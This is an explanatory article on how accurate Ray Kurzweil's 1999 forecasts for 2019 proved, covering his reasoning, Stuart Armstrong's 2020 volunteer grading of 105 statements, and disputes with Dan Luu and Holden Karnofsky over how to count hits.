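# How accurate were Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019?

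## What Kurzweil predicted for 2019 and how he arrived at it

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and forecaster whose companies developed a reading machine for blind people, a music synthesizer and speech recognition software. He began collecting data on the pace of technology around 1980, and has published forecasts for specific dates since *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote later that decade.

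Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 come from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, his second book on the future of technology, which Viking published in January 1999. He argued that computers would match the memory and computing speed of the human brain by around 2020 and would then surpass human intelligence. The last part of the book has a chapter each for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The 2019 chapter covers ten subjects, including "The Computer Itself", education, business, warfare, health and philosophy. Graders have assessed the 2009 and 2019 predictions separately, and the largest grading of the 2019 predictions divided the chapter into 105 statements.

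### A forecast in the present tense

Kurzweil writes the chapter as if he were living in 2019. He says computers "are now largely invisible" and keyboards "are rare, although they still exist". He attaches no probabilities, gives only a handful of figures, and does not say which sentences are predictions and which are background detail. When he writes that students "continue to gather together to exchange ideas", he may be predicting that schools will survive the arrival of software teachers, or he may just be adding detail.

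Readers ran into this problem with the 2009 predictions. In the comments under *Assessing Kurzweil*, an earlier volunteer grading, one reader pointed out that "X is Y" can mean that X is always, usually or sometimes Y, or Y at least once. Others argued over two sentences about transport. Kurzweil had predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be "predominantly conventional". A grader who counts the two sentences separately must give him credit for the conventional local roads even if nobody builds an intelligent highway.

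Each chapter also ends with a conversation between Kurzweil, still in 1999, and Molly, a fictional woman living in the year the chapter describes. The Molly of 2019 mentions a paste of microscopic trackers that children eat so that their parents can find them, and an engineered flu virus that killed sixteen thousand people in 2013. These details are more specific than most of the rest of the chapter, but Kurzweil probably did not intend them as forecasts. In the 2009 conversation, Molly tells him that new drugs have stopped most cancers from being major killers, and he answers that this was "not a prediction I was willing to make".

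### The law of accelerating returns

The theory behind the chapters is what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technological progress, above all in computing, speeds up exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next. His formal statement of it in 1999 was broader: "As order exponentially increases, time exponentially speeds up". He meant that the interval between important events keeps shrinking. By order he meant information that fits a purpose, such as survival for a living thing or profit for a stock-trading program. He argued that evolution accelerates because it builds on order it has already created. DNA preserved successful designs as a starting point for new ones, and engineers now use each generation of computers to design the next. Kurzweil regards technology as the continuation of biological evolution, so he expects it to accelerate in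 the same way.

He later narrowed the claim. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), an essay grading his own earlier forecasts, he applied the law to basic measures of information technology, chiefly capacity and price-performance (the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys). He conceded that the winning company, project or technical standard remains unpredictable. So does the number of blades on a razor, since razors are not an information technology.

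Kurzweil argued in 1999 that computing power would keep growing exponentially because whenever one technology levels off, another takes over. He acknowledged that exponential growth can end, giving the example of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they meet a predator or the limits of their habitat. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, described only the fifth computing technology in his series, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2020 and one of several possible successors, including stacked chips, carbon nanotubes and optical computing, to continue the growth "without missing a beat". His evidence was that the previous transitions had left no visible break in the growth curve. That pattern is real, but four transitions are weak evidence for predicting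 the timing of the fifth.

### Four steps from a curve to everyday life

Kurzweil does not present his method as a procedure. Still, most of the 2019 chapter depends on the same chain of reasoning:

1. Extend the price-performance curve of computing.
2. Read off how much computing power a given sum will buy at a given date.
3. Infer what products that power will make possible.
4. Infer from the products how people will live.

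Kurzweil based the curve on 49 machines built or designed between 1900 and 1998, plotting each by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. On a logarithmic scale, the points fell close to a straight line that bent slightly upward. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years until 1966, and about one year by the late 1990s. Kurzweil extrapolated this trend with some restraint, holding the doubling time at one year instead of assuming it would keep shrinking.

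To read off a date for brain-equivalent hardware he also needed a figure for the brain, which he estimated as follows:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 20 million billion calculations per second

By his account, $2,000 worth of neural-network chips could perform about 2 billion such calculations per second in 1997. Doubling every year for 23 years multiplies that by roughly 8.4 million, giving about 17 million billion by 2020, which he considered close enough to the brain figure. Ordinary personal computers do this kind of work less efficiently, and the same method had them matching the brain in 2025.

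Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing capacity is much less certain than the curve. He noted that other estimates were 10 to 1,000 times lower. If computing power doubles every year, even a thousandfold error moves the date by only ten years. A more serious question is whether counting signals across connections measures what a brain does.

Kurzweil's data cover the growth of computing power, but not the step from that power to products. He said an intelligent machine needs the right formulas, knowledge, and computation, and his curve measures only computation. He relied on argument for the other two. He thought that simple methods combined with enormous amounts of computing would solve a surprisingly wide range of problems, that neural networks and evolutionary algorithms would acquire much of their knowledge by learning, and that brain scans would reveal more methods to copy.

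Predicting whether people will adopt a product as a habit takes even more judgement, because it depends on cost, law, taste and the convenience of whatever they already use. Kurzweil recognised this. He described a life cycle in which early challengers to an established technology usually fail, as the cassette failed to displace the vinyl record before the compact disc succeeded, and he placed the electronic books of the 1990s among the failing challengers. But the life cycle only gives the order of events, so it can't be used to predict when they will happen.

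Kurzweil's prediction about software teachers depends heavily on the last two steps. The curve supports a claim about how much computing power a few thousand dollars would buy in 2019, but it doesn't establish that anyone would write a program that teaches well, and still less that schools and parents would hand most learning over to it. He described the book's projections as "based on readily measurable trends", which is accurate for the hardware forecasts but overstates the basis for the others.

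### One computer, two prices

Summaries of the book disagree about the price of the brain-equivalent computer because the book itself gives two figures. In the 2019 chapter, Kurzweil puts the price at $4,000 in 1999 dollars, but the annotated table of contents gives $1,000 for the same chapter. He also uses the lower figure in his discussion of hardware, but for "around the year 2020". Reviewers picked it up early. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a review from March 1999, lists the $1,000 machine in an entry dated 2020 to 2025.

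The $4,000 figure fits his arithmetic better. If $2,000 buys a brain's worth of computing in 2020 and price-performance doubles every year, the same power costs $4,000 in 2019 and $1,000 in 2021. The chapter's wording is the one to use for a prediction about 2019.

### The main predictions

In Kurzweil's 2019, the $4,000 device has computing power "approximately equal to the computational capability of the human brain". People rarely own one particular personal computer, because computers are everywhere, "in walls, tables, chairs, desks, clothing, jewelry, and bodies". People "routinely use three ...". These displays project images onto the retina and can either overlay the real surroundings or block them out.

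Many other predictions in the chapter depend on these displays. People read documents on them and make three-dimensional phone calls through them, and deaf people use them to read what others are saying. Without the displays, these predictions would probably fail together. A commenter under *Assessing Kurzweil* had noticed the same dependence among the 2009 predictions, where a grader could count a group of dependent statements as one error or several.

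Kurzweil predicted that virtual reality in 2019 would include touch, in an environment he described as "now widely available and fully convincing". People would need only what they wore for sight and sound, but they would have to step into a special booth for full touch, a condition he leaves out of his summary in the table of contents.

Kurzweil predicted that "high-quality speech-to-speech language translation for most common language pairs" would be "routinely available" and part of ordinary communication. He also predicted that automated driving systems would be highly reliable and "installed in nearly all roads". People would no longer be allowed to drive themselves on highways, and on local roads the system would stay engaged in case it had to prevent an accident. This driving forecast is a compound prediction. On a strict reading every part must hold, but a lenient grader could give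 credit for reliable automated driving alone.

In Kurzweil's 2019, "most learning is accomplished using intelligent software-based simulated teachers", and human teachers act mainly as mentors and counselors. In business, "the vast majority of transactions include a simulated person" with an animated personality and good command of spoken language. Often no human takes part, because the customer's software assistant deals directly with the seller's.

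Kurzweil is more cautious about private life. He predicts that in 2019 people "are beginning to have relationships with automated personalities", which may serve as their teachers, caregivers, companions or lovers, but that most people do not yet regard these personalities as equal to humans in subtlety. A prediction that people are "beginning to" do something is much easier to fulfil than one about "the vast majority", and a short paraphrase easily loses the difference.

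The boldest statement about health is that the expected life span has "substantially increased again, to over one hundred". Kurzweil compares this with the earlier rise from less than forty, so he evidently means average life expectancy, not the age that a few people reach. This prediction is also one of the least related to the computing curve. In the 2009 conversation with Molly, Kurzweil calls bioengineering "clearly an information-based technology" but admits that the book touches on it only tangentially.

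Kurzweil predicted that some problems would persist. Privacy would remain a major political issue, with "each individual's practically every move stored in a database somewhere". The "human underclass" would also remain a major issue. Society would be able to afford necessities for everyone, but people would still argue over responsibility and opportunity.

### How exact the dates were meant to be

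In 1999, Kurzweil wrote that his hardware projections might be "off by a year or two". In 2010 he claimed much more leeway, writing that the book's predictions were "specified by decades (not years)", so that each date, including the chapter title "2019", stood for a period around the named year. When he scored his predictions for 2009, he therefore used a category called "essentially correct" for those he expected to come true within the next couple of years.

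He defended this with a bet he had made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. A computer passes if a human judge, questioning it and a person in writing, cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil granted that Kapor would win the money if a machine failed in 2029 and passed in 2033, but he argued that his own picture of the future would still be the right one, because his critics had expected the event centuries later or never. This is a reasonable way to settle a dispute between two worldviews, but it is less helpful for grading dated predictions, where a delay of a few years may be what the grader wants to measure.

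Kurzweil also did not say where the periods begin and end. A decade centred on 2019 would run from about 2014 to 2024. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in that time, so a hardware forecast that could apply to any point in the decade is very loose.

Stuart Armstrong, who organised the 2020 volunteer grading, read dates strictly. In his instructions to raters, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told them to count a prediction as true if it was true in 2019. He gave the example of a hypothetical forecast of a major pandemic, which would be false or weakly false if dated "in 2018" but true or weakly true if dated "around 2018". Kurzweil's position in 2010 amounts to asking graders to treat every date in the book as approximate.

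The looser reading can only help Kurzweil on most of his 2019 predictions, since a technology that arrives in 2022 then counts as a hit instead of a miss. It also means that nobody could have finished the grading in 2020. But it can hurt him on the few predictions about what would not yet have happened, such as his statement that, by general consensus, no computer had passed a valid Turing test. The further a grader extends the period to count late arrivals, the more time there is for events to prove these predictions wrong.

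## The 2020 volunteer grading of 105 predictions

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran the largest grading of the 2019 predictions in April and May 2020. He listed every statement in Kurzweil's chapter that was phrased as a prediction, 105 in all, and appealed for volunteers on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Forty-six people signed up with valid email addresses, and 34 of them returned ratings.

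### How the grading worked

Armstrong sent the volunteers a file with the 105 statements in random order and asked each person to attempt at least ten. They worked down from the top, rating each statement 1 for true, 2 for weakly true, 3 for cannot decide, 4 for weakly false or 5 for false. Because the order was random, someone who stopped after forty statements had still rated a random forty, rather than just the opening of the chapter, which is all about computers.

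Many of the sentences depend on the ones around them for their meaning, so Armstrong added some context in square brackets and gave the volunteers the full list in its original order. He told them to go by their intuitive reading where Kurzweil's wording was ambiguous.

The volunteers had to judge the predictions strictly for 2019 and ignore the effects of COVID-19. This mattered for at least two predictions: that most teaching would be remote, and that most meetings would be. Both were false in 2019 but looked true by April 2020. Giving Kurzweil credit for them would have been odd, since he was describing normal life rather than an emergency.

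The volunteers also had to disregard how bold or trivial a statement was. Armstrong's example was that "people will breathe oxygen" counts as true. This rule spares raters from guessing what seemed obvious in 1999, which is very hard in hindsight. But it also means that a safe statement counts as much as a daring one, so the results don't show how difficult the predictions were.

### What the volunteers found

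The 34 volunteers produced 3,078 ratings, about 29 per statement. Twenty-four people rated all 105 statements, and the other ten rated about 56 on average. Five answers were question marks, which Armstrong recorded as "cannot decide".

He added up all the ratings and worked out what percentage fell on each point of the scale. These percentages are vote shares:

| Rating | Vote share |
|---|---|
| True | about 12% |
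| Weakly true | about 12% |
| Cannot decide | about 10% |
| Weakly false | about 15% |
| False | 50 to 52% |

Roughly half of all the ratings were therefore "false", and the rest were spread fairly evenly over the other four points.

Armstrong calculated the standard deviation of the ratings for each statement to see how much the volunteers agreed. It is 0 if everyone gives the same rating, 1.4 if the ratings fall equally on all five points, and 2 if half the raters say "true" and half say "false". The average across statements was 0.97, which he called a medium tendency to agree.

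The first statement was that computers are largely invisible and embedded everywhere from walls to jewelry. Nobody rated it true, two people rated it weakly true, one could not decide, eleven rated it weakly false and sixteen rated it false. The mean score was 4.4, and the standard deviation of 0.84 indicates slightly better than average agreement. A reader later called these ratings unjustifiable, because keys, toothbrushes, headphones and charging cables now routinely contain small computers. The raters apparently had in mind chairs and clothes, which mostly don't. The instructions didn't require them to look anything up.

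The volunteers agreed perfectly on only five statements, and they graded all five "false". All five concerned virtual presence and touch, including the claims that phone calls routinely carry three-dimensional images, that these images can fool people about whether someone is physically present, and that the artificial touch environment is widely available and fully convincing. Because the five are closely related, they are better read as one large miss than as five independent ones. One reader had worried that some volunteer would reverse the scale and use 5 for "true", but anyone who did so consistently would have broken the agreement on these statements.

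The volunteers gave the best mean score, 1.3, to statement 83, that the human underclass "continues as an issue". Armstrong argued that this prediction was not trivial, because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. Statement 82 came next, with a mean of 1.4. It combines three predictions: people use near-unbreakable encryption, privacy is still a major political issue, and a database somewhere records practically every move a person makes. Armstrong considered it non-trivial for 1999, and it is the more impressive of the two. Neither statement depends much on the exact growth rate of computing, though cheap storage helps to fill the databases.

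The raters disagreed most about statement 37, which said that computation is everywhere and that a student's not having a computer is "rarely an issue". Its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7, and a figure above 1.4 means that ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale. Armstrong suspected that people differed on how widely "everywhere" applied and whose difficulties counted. Statement 16, the next most disputed at 1.6, said that electronic devices had "fully replaced" rotating memories and other electromechanical computing devices. Spinning hard disks had largely disappeared from laptops by 2019, but not from data centres. A rater who took "fully" literally had to say "false", as Armstrong did, but one judging the general trend could reasonably say "true".

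Statement 20, that scientists now fully accept that the brain is made up of many specialised regions, all wired differently, drew an unusually high number of "cannot decide" ratings. A reader pointed out that anatomists had known this long before 1999. In the book, the sentence leads up to the claim that researchers are beginning to understand the brain's algorithms and apply them to artificial neural networks. Kurzweil probably needed it for the flow of the paragraph, and Armstrong included it because it had the grammatical form of a prediction. Cutting a narrative into 105 pieces will produce some sentences of this kind.

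### The 2013 grading of the 2009 predictions

Armstrong had already run the same exercise on Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, he divided them into 172 statements and recruited 18 volunteers, nine of whom submitted ratings. Of those ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". For 2019, the figures were about 24% and 66%, so Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were much less accurate than his ten-year ones.

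In the earlier assessment, the nine volunteers gave 531 ratings, or about three per statement, compared with 29 per statement in 2020. One of them, Olivia Schaefer, gave almost a third of the ratings by rating all 172 statements. To check whether the busiest raters had skewed the result, Armstrong averaged over people instead of over ratings and found very little difference.

A parallel group on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works, was considerably harsher, with 30% of ratings on the true side and 57% on the false side. *Assessing Kurzweil* treats this group as a separate check. Its members chose which statements to rate and could see one another's answers, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that using different raters can shift the total by ten percentage points or more.

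The rules also changed between the two gradings. In 2013, Armstrong counted a prediction for 2009 as true if it came true by 2011, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many of his ideas into a ten-year format. He was stricter about vague wording, telling raters to give no benefit of the doubt and to ask whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing the prediction. In 2020 he dropped the grace period and asked only for an intuitive reading. These changes may explain some of the fall from 42% to 24%, but probably not most of it, since two extra years would not have made the predictions about convincing artificial touch come true.

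### Shares of votes and shares of predictions

Press reports soon presented shares of the ratings as shares of the predictions. In June 2020, Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported that the assessors had categorised "just 12% of Kurzweil's predictions as true", but Armstrong's figure was 12% of the ratings.

Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed the records of several futurists in 2022, objected strongly to this reading. He called the total of all votes a "nonsensical number" that gives very little information about how many predictions came true.

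The same percentage of "true" votes can result from very different judgments of the predictions. Suppose 25 people rate 25 predictions. If three people vote "true" and 22 vote "false" on every prediction, 12% of the votes are "true", even though a large majority has rejected every prediction. If all 25 people instead agree that three of the predictions are true and the other 22 are false, 12% of the votes are still "true", but now the raters have unanimously judged 12% of the predictions to be true.

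Luu therefore went back to the spreadsheet and looked at each prediction's mean rating. After the 1.3 and 1.4 that Armstrong had mentioned, the next best means were 1.45 and 1.6. When the means are rounded to the nearest point on the scale, only three of the 105 predictions are "true" and 32 are "false".

He also complained about missing ratings. Armstrong had told volunteers to work through the list in order until they stopped, but some skipped statements. If raters tend to skip the hard statements, the easy ones get too much weight in the total.

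### How much of the objection survives

The complaint about missing ratings matters little. The 24 people who rated everything supplied 82% of the ratings. Armstrong counted four volunteers who had left gaps, and when he excluded them the results stayed the same to two significant figures. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply published on LessWrong in September 2022, removed nine raters with substantial gaps and recounted the true predictions by mean, median and most common rating, with identical results.

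Luu's main point, that 12% of votes is not 12% of predictions, is correct. But his own figure of three is also flawed, because averaging pulls scores towards the middle. If 25 of 29 raters say "true" and four say "false", the mean is 1.55, which rounds to "weakly true". So a prediction that 86% of raters call "true" can still fail Luu's test. Likewise, 25 votes for "false" and four for "true" give 4.45, which rounds to "weakly false". Switching from votes to means therefore also helps Kurzweil, because it cuts "false" from about 50% of the votes to 30% of the predictions.

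Small errors in the scores could also change which predictions pass the cutoff. With 29 raters and a typical amount of disagreement, a mean score has a margin of error of about 0.2, and the third-best prediction passed by only 0.05.

Statement 47, on cochlear implants (electronic devices that give deaf people a sense of sound), had a mean rating of about 2.5, which suggests a lukewarm verdict, but the raters were split. More of them chose "true" than any other answer, but many others chose 4 or 5. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* attributes this to vague wording. The raters probably had different ideas of what "very effective" and "widely used" meant, or had not looked up the numbers.

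The reply gives counts for four possible rules:

| Rule for calling a prediction true | Predictions out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Mean score below 1.5 | 3 |
| Median rating is "true" | 6 |
| Mean score below 2 | 8 |
| "True" is the most common rating | 14 |

The last rule gives 13%, so the figure that Luu dismissed is very close to one defensible count of predictions. That is partly luck, as the invented case shows. The rule is also generous, because with five options, far fewer than half the raters may have chosen the most common rating. The median is easier to interpret, because it counts the six predictions that at least half of their raters called "true". 6% is probably the fairest single figure for the share of the 2019 predictions that the volunteers judged plainly true.

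Kurzweil's record does not look good by any of the counts. When rounded means are used instead of votes, the share of "true" falls to a quarter of its previous level, and the share of "false" falls to about three fifths. The raters often agreed that a prediction had failed but seldom that one had come true.

### Mediocre, fine or worse

The dispute began with Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know whether anyone can usefully predict technology decades ahead, because he was relying on such forecasts about advanced AI. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), he cited both of Armstrong's gradings and placed Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", "too aggressive overall, but with some notable hits". He reported that 52% of the predictions for 2019 were flatly false and that the false and weakly false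 ones outnumbered the true and weakly true by almost three to one. These figures were shares of votes, which he too mistook for shares of predictions.

Luu replied that Karnofsky had rounded up twice, first by accepting 12% where the data supported perhaps 3%, and then by adding the "weakly true" ratings. In Luu's view, a prediction that is less than true is false as written. The first charge is fair, but Karnofsky's verdict doesn't depend much on the 12%. The second is a disagreement about what to measure. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* points out that someone who forecasts an unlikely event for 2010 and sees it happen in 2011 is wrong in a very different way from someone whose event never happens, though a strict count treats both as failures.

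Karnofsky's own benchmark is a better test of his verdict. His essay also discusses predictions by three science fiction writers, which the consultancy Arb Research collected and scored for him. Excluding ambiguous cases and near misses, Isaac Asimov got 44% right, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%, a result Karnofsky called "really bad". Excluding "cannot decide" votes, about 27% of the votes on Kurzweil's 2019 predictions were "true" or "weakly true". That is lower than Heinlein's score, even though Heinlein was predicting further ahead, by at least thirty years. The comparison is rough, since different people did the scoring under different rules and Kurzweil's figure is a share of votes rather than predictions. The same calculation gives Kurzweil 48% for his 2009 predictions, about the same as Clarke. "Mediocre" is a reasonable description of the two sets together, but too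 generous for the 2019 predictions alone.

Karnofsky also made allowance for how bold Kurzweil's predictions were. Luu, who graded a different list of Kurzweil's predictions, answered that boldness deserves credit only if the bold predictions are the ones that succeed. Armstrong's results give Luu's view some support, since the best-scoring statement said that a social problem would persist, while the five unanimous failures were among the boldest in the chapter.

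### Who the raters were

Luu also objected that most of the raters came from LessWrong and its surrounding community. He argued that online forums often vote up plainly wrong comments, so there is no reason to trust their members' collective judgement here. Arb Research had dealt with this kind of problem by reviewing the scores and paying people who found mistakes, while Armstrong had no such safeguard.

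Luu offered only weak evidence about the forum itself, a single comment about why few cars have six doors. Readers who tracked it down found that it had only five upvotes and may well have been right. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* adds that Armstrong's raters were not a random sample of popular commenters. Nearly half of them let him publish their names, and many have written enough online that a sceptical reader can judge how they think.

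Still, 34 volunteers from one community are likely to share some habits and blind spots, and adding more volunteers from that community wouldn't cancel these out. This could push the scores either way. People who follow technology closely are more likely to know about obscure products that would count in Kurzweil's favour, but they may also have less patience with loose wording. The independent safeguard Luu wanted would have been most useful for statements such as the one on cochlear implants, where somebody could have looked up the number of users and told everyone before they voted.

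## Grades from Kurzweil, single reviewers and the press

The most widely quoted grade for Kurzweil's forecasts, 86%, is one he gave himself. In a 2010 essay, he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups add up to 127, or 86%.

That score covers only the 2009 predictions, but admirers have cited it as if it covered all his predictions. Luu quotes Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, describing it as the score for "the 147 predictions that Kurzweil has made since the 1990's". A reader who saw that description would expect most of the predictions in the 2019 chapter to have come true as well.

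### How Kurzweil gave himself credit

One of the 12 "essentially correct" predictions was that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked by "body LANs" (local area networks). Kurzweil imagined someone sitting at a desk and counted the phone, camera, music player or headset in their pockets, plus the notebook computer and printer on the desk. The printer, however, is around the person's body only while they sit near it. He noted that many of these devices contain more than one computer, which brought his count "close to a dozen". He expected the total to pass twelve soon because he counted each core of a multi-core processor as a computer.

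He also marked as correct his prediction that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". Some of his examples fit, such as health monitors woven into undergarments and a running shoe with a microprocessor in the sole. Others are just devices that people carry in their pockets, and one is a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. To support his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, he pointed out that most image sensor chips were already built this way. But he also cited a forecast that one type of 3D chip would reach 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015, which suggests that type was not yet in common use in 2009.

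Kurzweil interpreted his predictions narrowly when that helped him. For example, he defended his prediction of displays that project images directly onto the eye by saying that some existed and that he had never said they would be common.

Kurzweil's case is better on supercomputers. He had predicted that a top machine would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. In 2010, IBM was building a machine to reach that speed in 2012, nearly eight times as fast as the fastest then running. If speed doubles every year, an eightfold gap takes three years to close, so Kurzweil's "off by a few years" was reasonable, although the prediction was still wrong for 2009.

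The number of predictions depended on how Kurzweil divided the text. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie reproduced a tally that Kurzweil had sent to the blogger Michael Anissimov that January. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, for a score of 94%. By October he counted 147 predictions. Both tallies had three outright misses, if two predictions that were "about 10 years off" count as misses, but the partially correct group grew from 3 to 17.

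Kurzweil sent that tally in response to Anissimov's list of seven predictions that seemed wrong. He objected to judging the whole set by seven failures. That is fair, but grading every item doesn't help much if the grader stretches the meaning of the difficult ones. Only 42% of the ratings Armstrong's 2013 volunteers gave for the same chapter were on the true side. *Assessing Kurzweil* still called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", on the grounds that these weren't yes-or-no questions and even 30% would be much better than chance.

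### What journalists examined

In 2005, Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010, becoming small enough to embed in clothing and the environment. Rennie argued in IEEE Spectrum that if smartphones and tablets fulfil this prediction, it was already true in 2005, because BlackBerry and Treo phones had been on sale since 2002. A forecaster deserves no credit for foresight if a prediction is read so loosely that it was already true when made. The same objection applies to the computers in pockets, since by Rennie's account smartphones and handheld organisers appeared in the mid-1990s, before Kurzweil's book came out.

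Rennie also questioned how original Kurzweil's successful predictions were. Admirers often praise him for predicting in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks, but by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals on Minitel, a national online service, to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

Rennie's argument about dates is harder for Kurzweil to answer. Kurzweil says he began studying trends because inventions usually fail through bad timing. Rennie wrote that anyone who followed Kurzweil's forecasts and launched a product in the 1990s that relied on self-driving cars or live speech translation could be in trouble. Forecasting a technology several years too early is therefore a serious error for the purpose Kurzweil gives.

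*Ray Kurzweil claims 2009 predictions mostly inarguably accurate*, a 2012 news item, reports that Kurzweil answered criticism from the Forbes writer Alex Knapp by claiming that about 80% of his predictions for 2009 had proved correct or essentially correct. He added that people in the 1990s had thought technologies such as self-driving cars "crazy and centuries away". Their disbelief isn't evidence that a prediction was accurate, though it may show that it was bold.

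Slashdot reported Armstrong's results for the 2019 predictions and did no grading of its own. It named two predictions as the most accurate, and one reader took these to be the only two that had come true.

### Three reviews of the 2019 predictions

In a 2017 blog post, *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations*, the economist Arnold Kling wrote that most of the predictions for 2009 had come true only in the previous few years. The only one he could think of that had come early was Amazon's Kindle reader, which appeared in 2007. He expected roughly half of the 2019 predictions to come true between 2025 and 2030 and the rest later.

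Kling's estimate is an impression rather than a count. He didn't say which predictions belonged to which half, and one of his readers called the estimate a "throw away sentence" for that reason. He thought awkward hardware (such as uncomfortable earbuds and headsets) and "cultural drag" had delayed many products. His example of cultural drag was roads reserved for self-driving cars, which he thought were arguably possible already but which the public was not ready to accept.

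Kurzweil rated his prediction about the dozen computers "essentially correct". Kling said it "seems wrong", but that smartphones now did most of what Kurzweil had expected those computers to do. Kling's assessment is more informative because it shows that most of the functions arrived, but in a different form.

*Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post published that May, compares eleven predictions with reality. For example, Kurzweil predicted an expected life span of over one hundred, but the post cites the American figure of 78.9 years and a report that the figure had fallen three years in a row. The post concludes that Kurzweil was "very far off the mark". That is indisputable for life expectancy, but a list of bad predictions can't show how many good ones there were. Kurzweil had complained about this selection problem in 2010.

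The writer Indrajit Samarajiva, who had loved the book as a teenager, was even harsher. In *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong* (2023), he graded eleven groups of predictions, ten as wrong and one as right. He backed some of his verdicts with data. For example, Kurzweil had said that people would rarely use paper books, and Samarajiva cited a 2021 Pew Research Center survey in which 65% of American adults had read one in the past year.

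His score is hard to interpret because he graded predictions in groups. One group combines simulated salespeople, automated driving and relationships with artificial personalities, and he gave all three a single "wrong". These predictions have little in common, and the last says only that people are "beginning to" have such relationships, so it needed its own grade.

Samarajiva's one "right" is also doubtful. Kurzweil had predicted widespread reports of computers passing the Turing test, though in tests that would not satisfy knowledgeable observers. Samarajiva marked this right because he thought ChatGPT could pass in 2023, but he said the answer for 2019 was no. Kurzweil therefore scored zero out of eleven for 2019 by Samarajiva's own verdicts. However, Samarajiva judged whether computers could pass the test, while Kurzweil had predicted reports that they had passed it.

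### Luu's 7%

Luu, who criticised Armstrong's totals, also did his own grading of Kurzweil's predictions in 2022. He found 4 out of 59 correct, or 7%. Including some arguable cases that he had left out would raise the score to 7 out of 62, or 11%.

He took his list from the version of the Wikipedia article that Diamandis had cited to support the 86% figure, so his result is a good reply to Diamandis but an imperfect measure of the 2019 chapter. More than half of the list concerns 2019, but it draws on several of Kurzweil's books and starts with a voice-activated typewriter for 1985. It omits the life expectancy prediction, which was a clear miss, and Kurzweil's 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, which was a clear hit.

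Luu read the predictions strictly, requiring every claim to be true when a sentence joined several with "and". For example, Kurzweil had predicted personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books for 2009, and Luu marked that prediction wrong because only the book-sized ones had arrived.

The 2019 predictions that Luu passed included cochlear implants, better machine translation, and continued economic growth without a global collapse. He considered these safe bets. The number of cochlear implants had grown slowly and steadily since 1999, so predicting wide use did not require a theory of accelerating progress. He passed the translation prediction only because he found it "basically meaningless", since translation was obviously much better in 2019 than in 1999.

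That last criticism applies more to Wikipedia than to Kurzweil. In Wikipedia's list, translating machines are "of much higher quality", which almost any improvement would satisfy. Kurzweil himself specified speech-to-speech translation for most common language pairs, which is much more definite.

Luu also declined to score the prediction of a $4,000 computer with the power of a human brain, because he regards raw calculations per second as a meaningless measure of performance. He has a good case, but the 7% therefore leaves out the prediction most closely tied to Kurzweil's data.

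Luu used Kurzweil's safe predictions to argue against giving him extra credit for boldness. In his example, someone makes 40 safe predictions, of which 7 come true, and 22 bold ones, which all fail. The difficulty of the bold predictions doesn't excuse the low score, because none of them added any correct answers. The reasoning is sound, but Luu invented the numbers and did not sort Kurzweil's predictions into safe and bold, so he supports the argument with only a few examples.

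### One prediction under three rules

The 86% and the 7% come from different lists, and the list behind the 7% includes many forecasts that looked further ahead. But much of the difference comes from how the graders handled compound predictions, such as "Massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use", from the Wikipedia list for 2019.

Neural networks are programs that learn from examples, using layers of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. Genetic algorithms generate many candidate solutions to a problem, keep the best, and alter and recombine them over many rounds. Interest in neural networks surged after 2012, and by 2019 they were widely used for tasks such as translation and speech recognition, while genetic algorithms remained a specialist tool.

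| Rule | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | The more important half came true, and some engineers do use genetic algorithms | True: 1 point |
| Partial credit | One of the two parts came true | Half true: 0.5 points |
| Strict | Both parts had to come true | False: 0 points |

Luu marked it "no" and drew attention to the "and". On Armstrong's scale, a volunteer could reasonably have chosen "weakly true".

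The wording of a prediction matters as much as the grading rule. Kurzweil wrote that the majority of all computing would be devoted to neural networks and genetic algorithms, whereas Wikipedia's paraphrase has only "wide use". The paraphrase helps him, because his own version is much harder to satisfy and even a lenient grader would hesitate to pass it for 2019.

These choices can change the score for a whole list greatly. Suppose every prediction has three parts, each with an independent 60% chance of coming true. A strict grader who requires all three parts to be true would pass about 22% of the predictions (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). A grader who gives partial credit would award 60% on average. A lenient grader who accepts any single true part would pass about 94% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). The gap is smaller when the parts of a prediction tend to be true or false together, as in many of the predictions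 about virtual reality.

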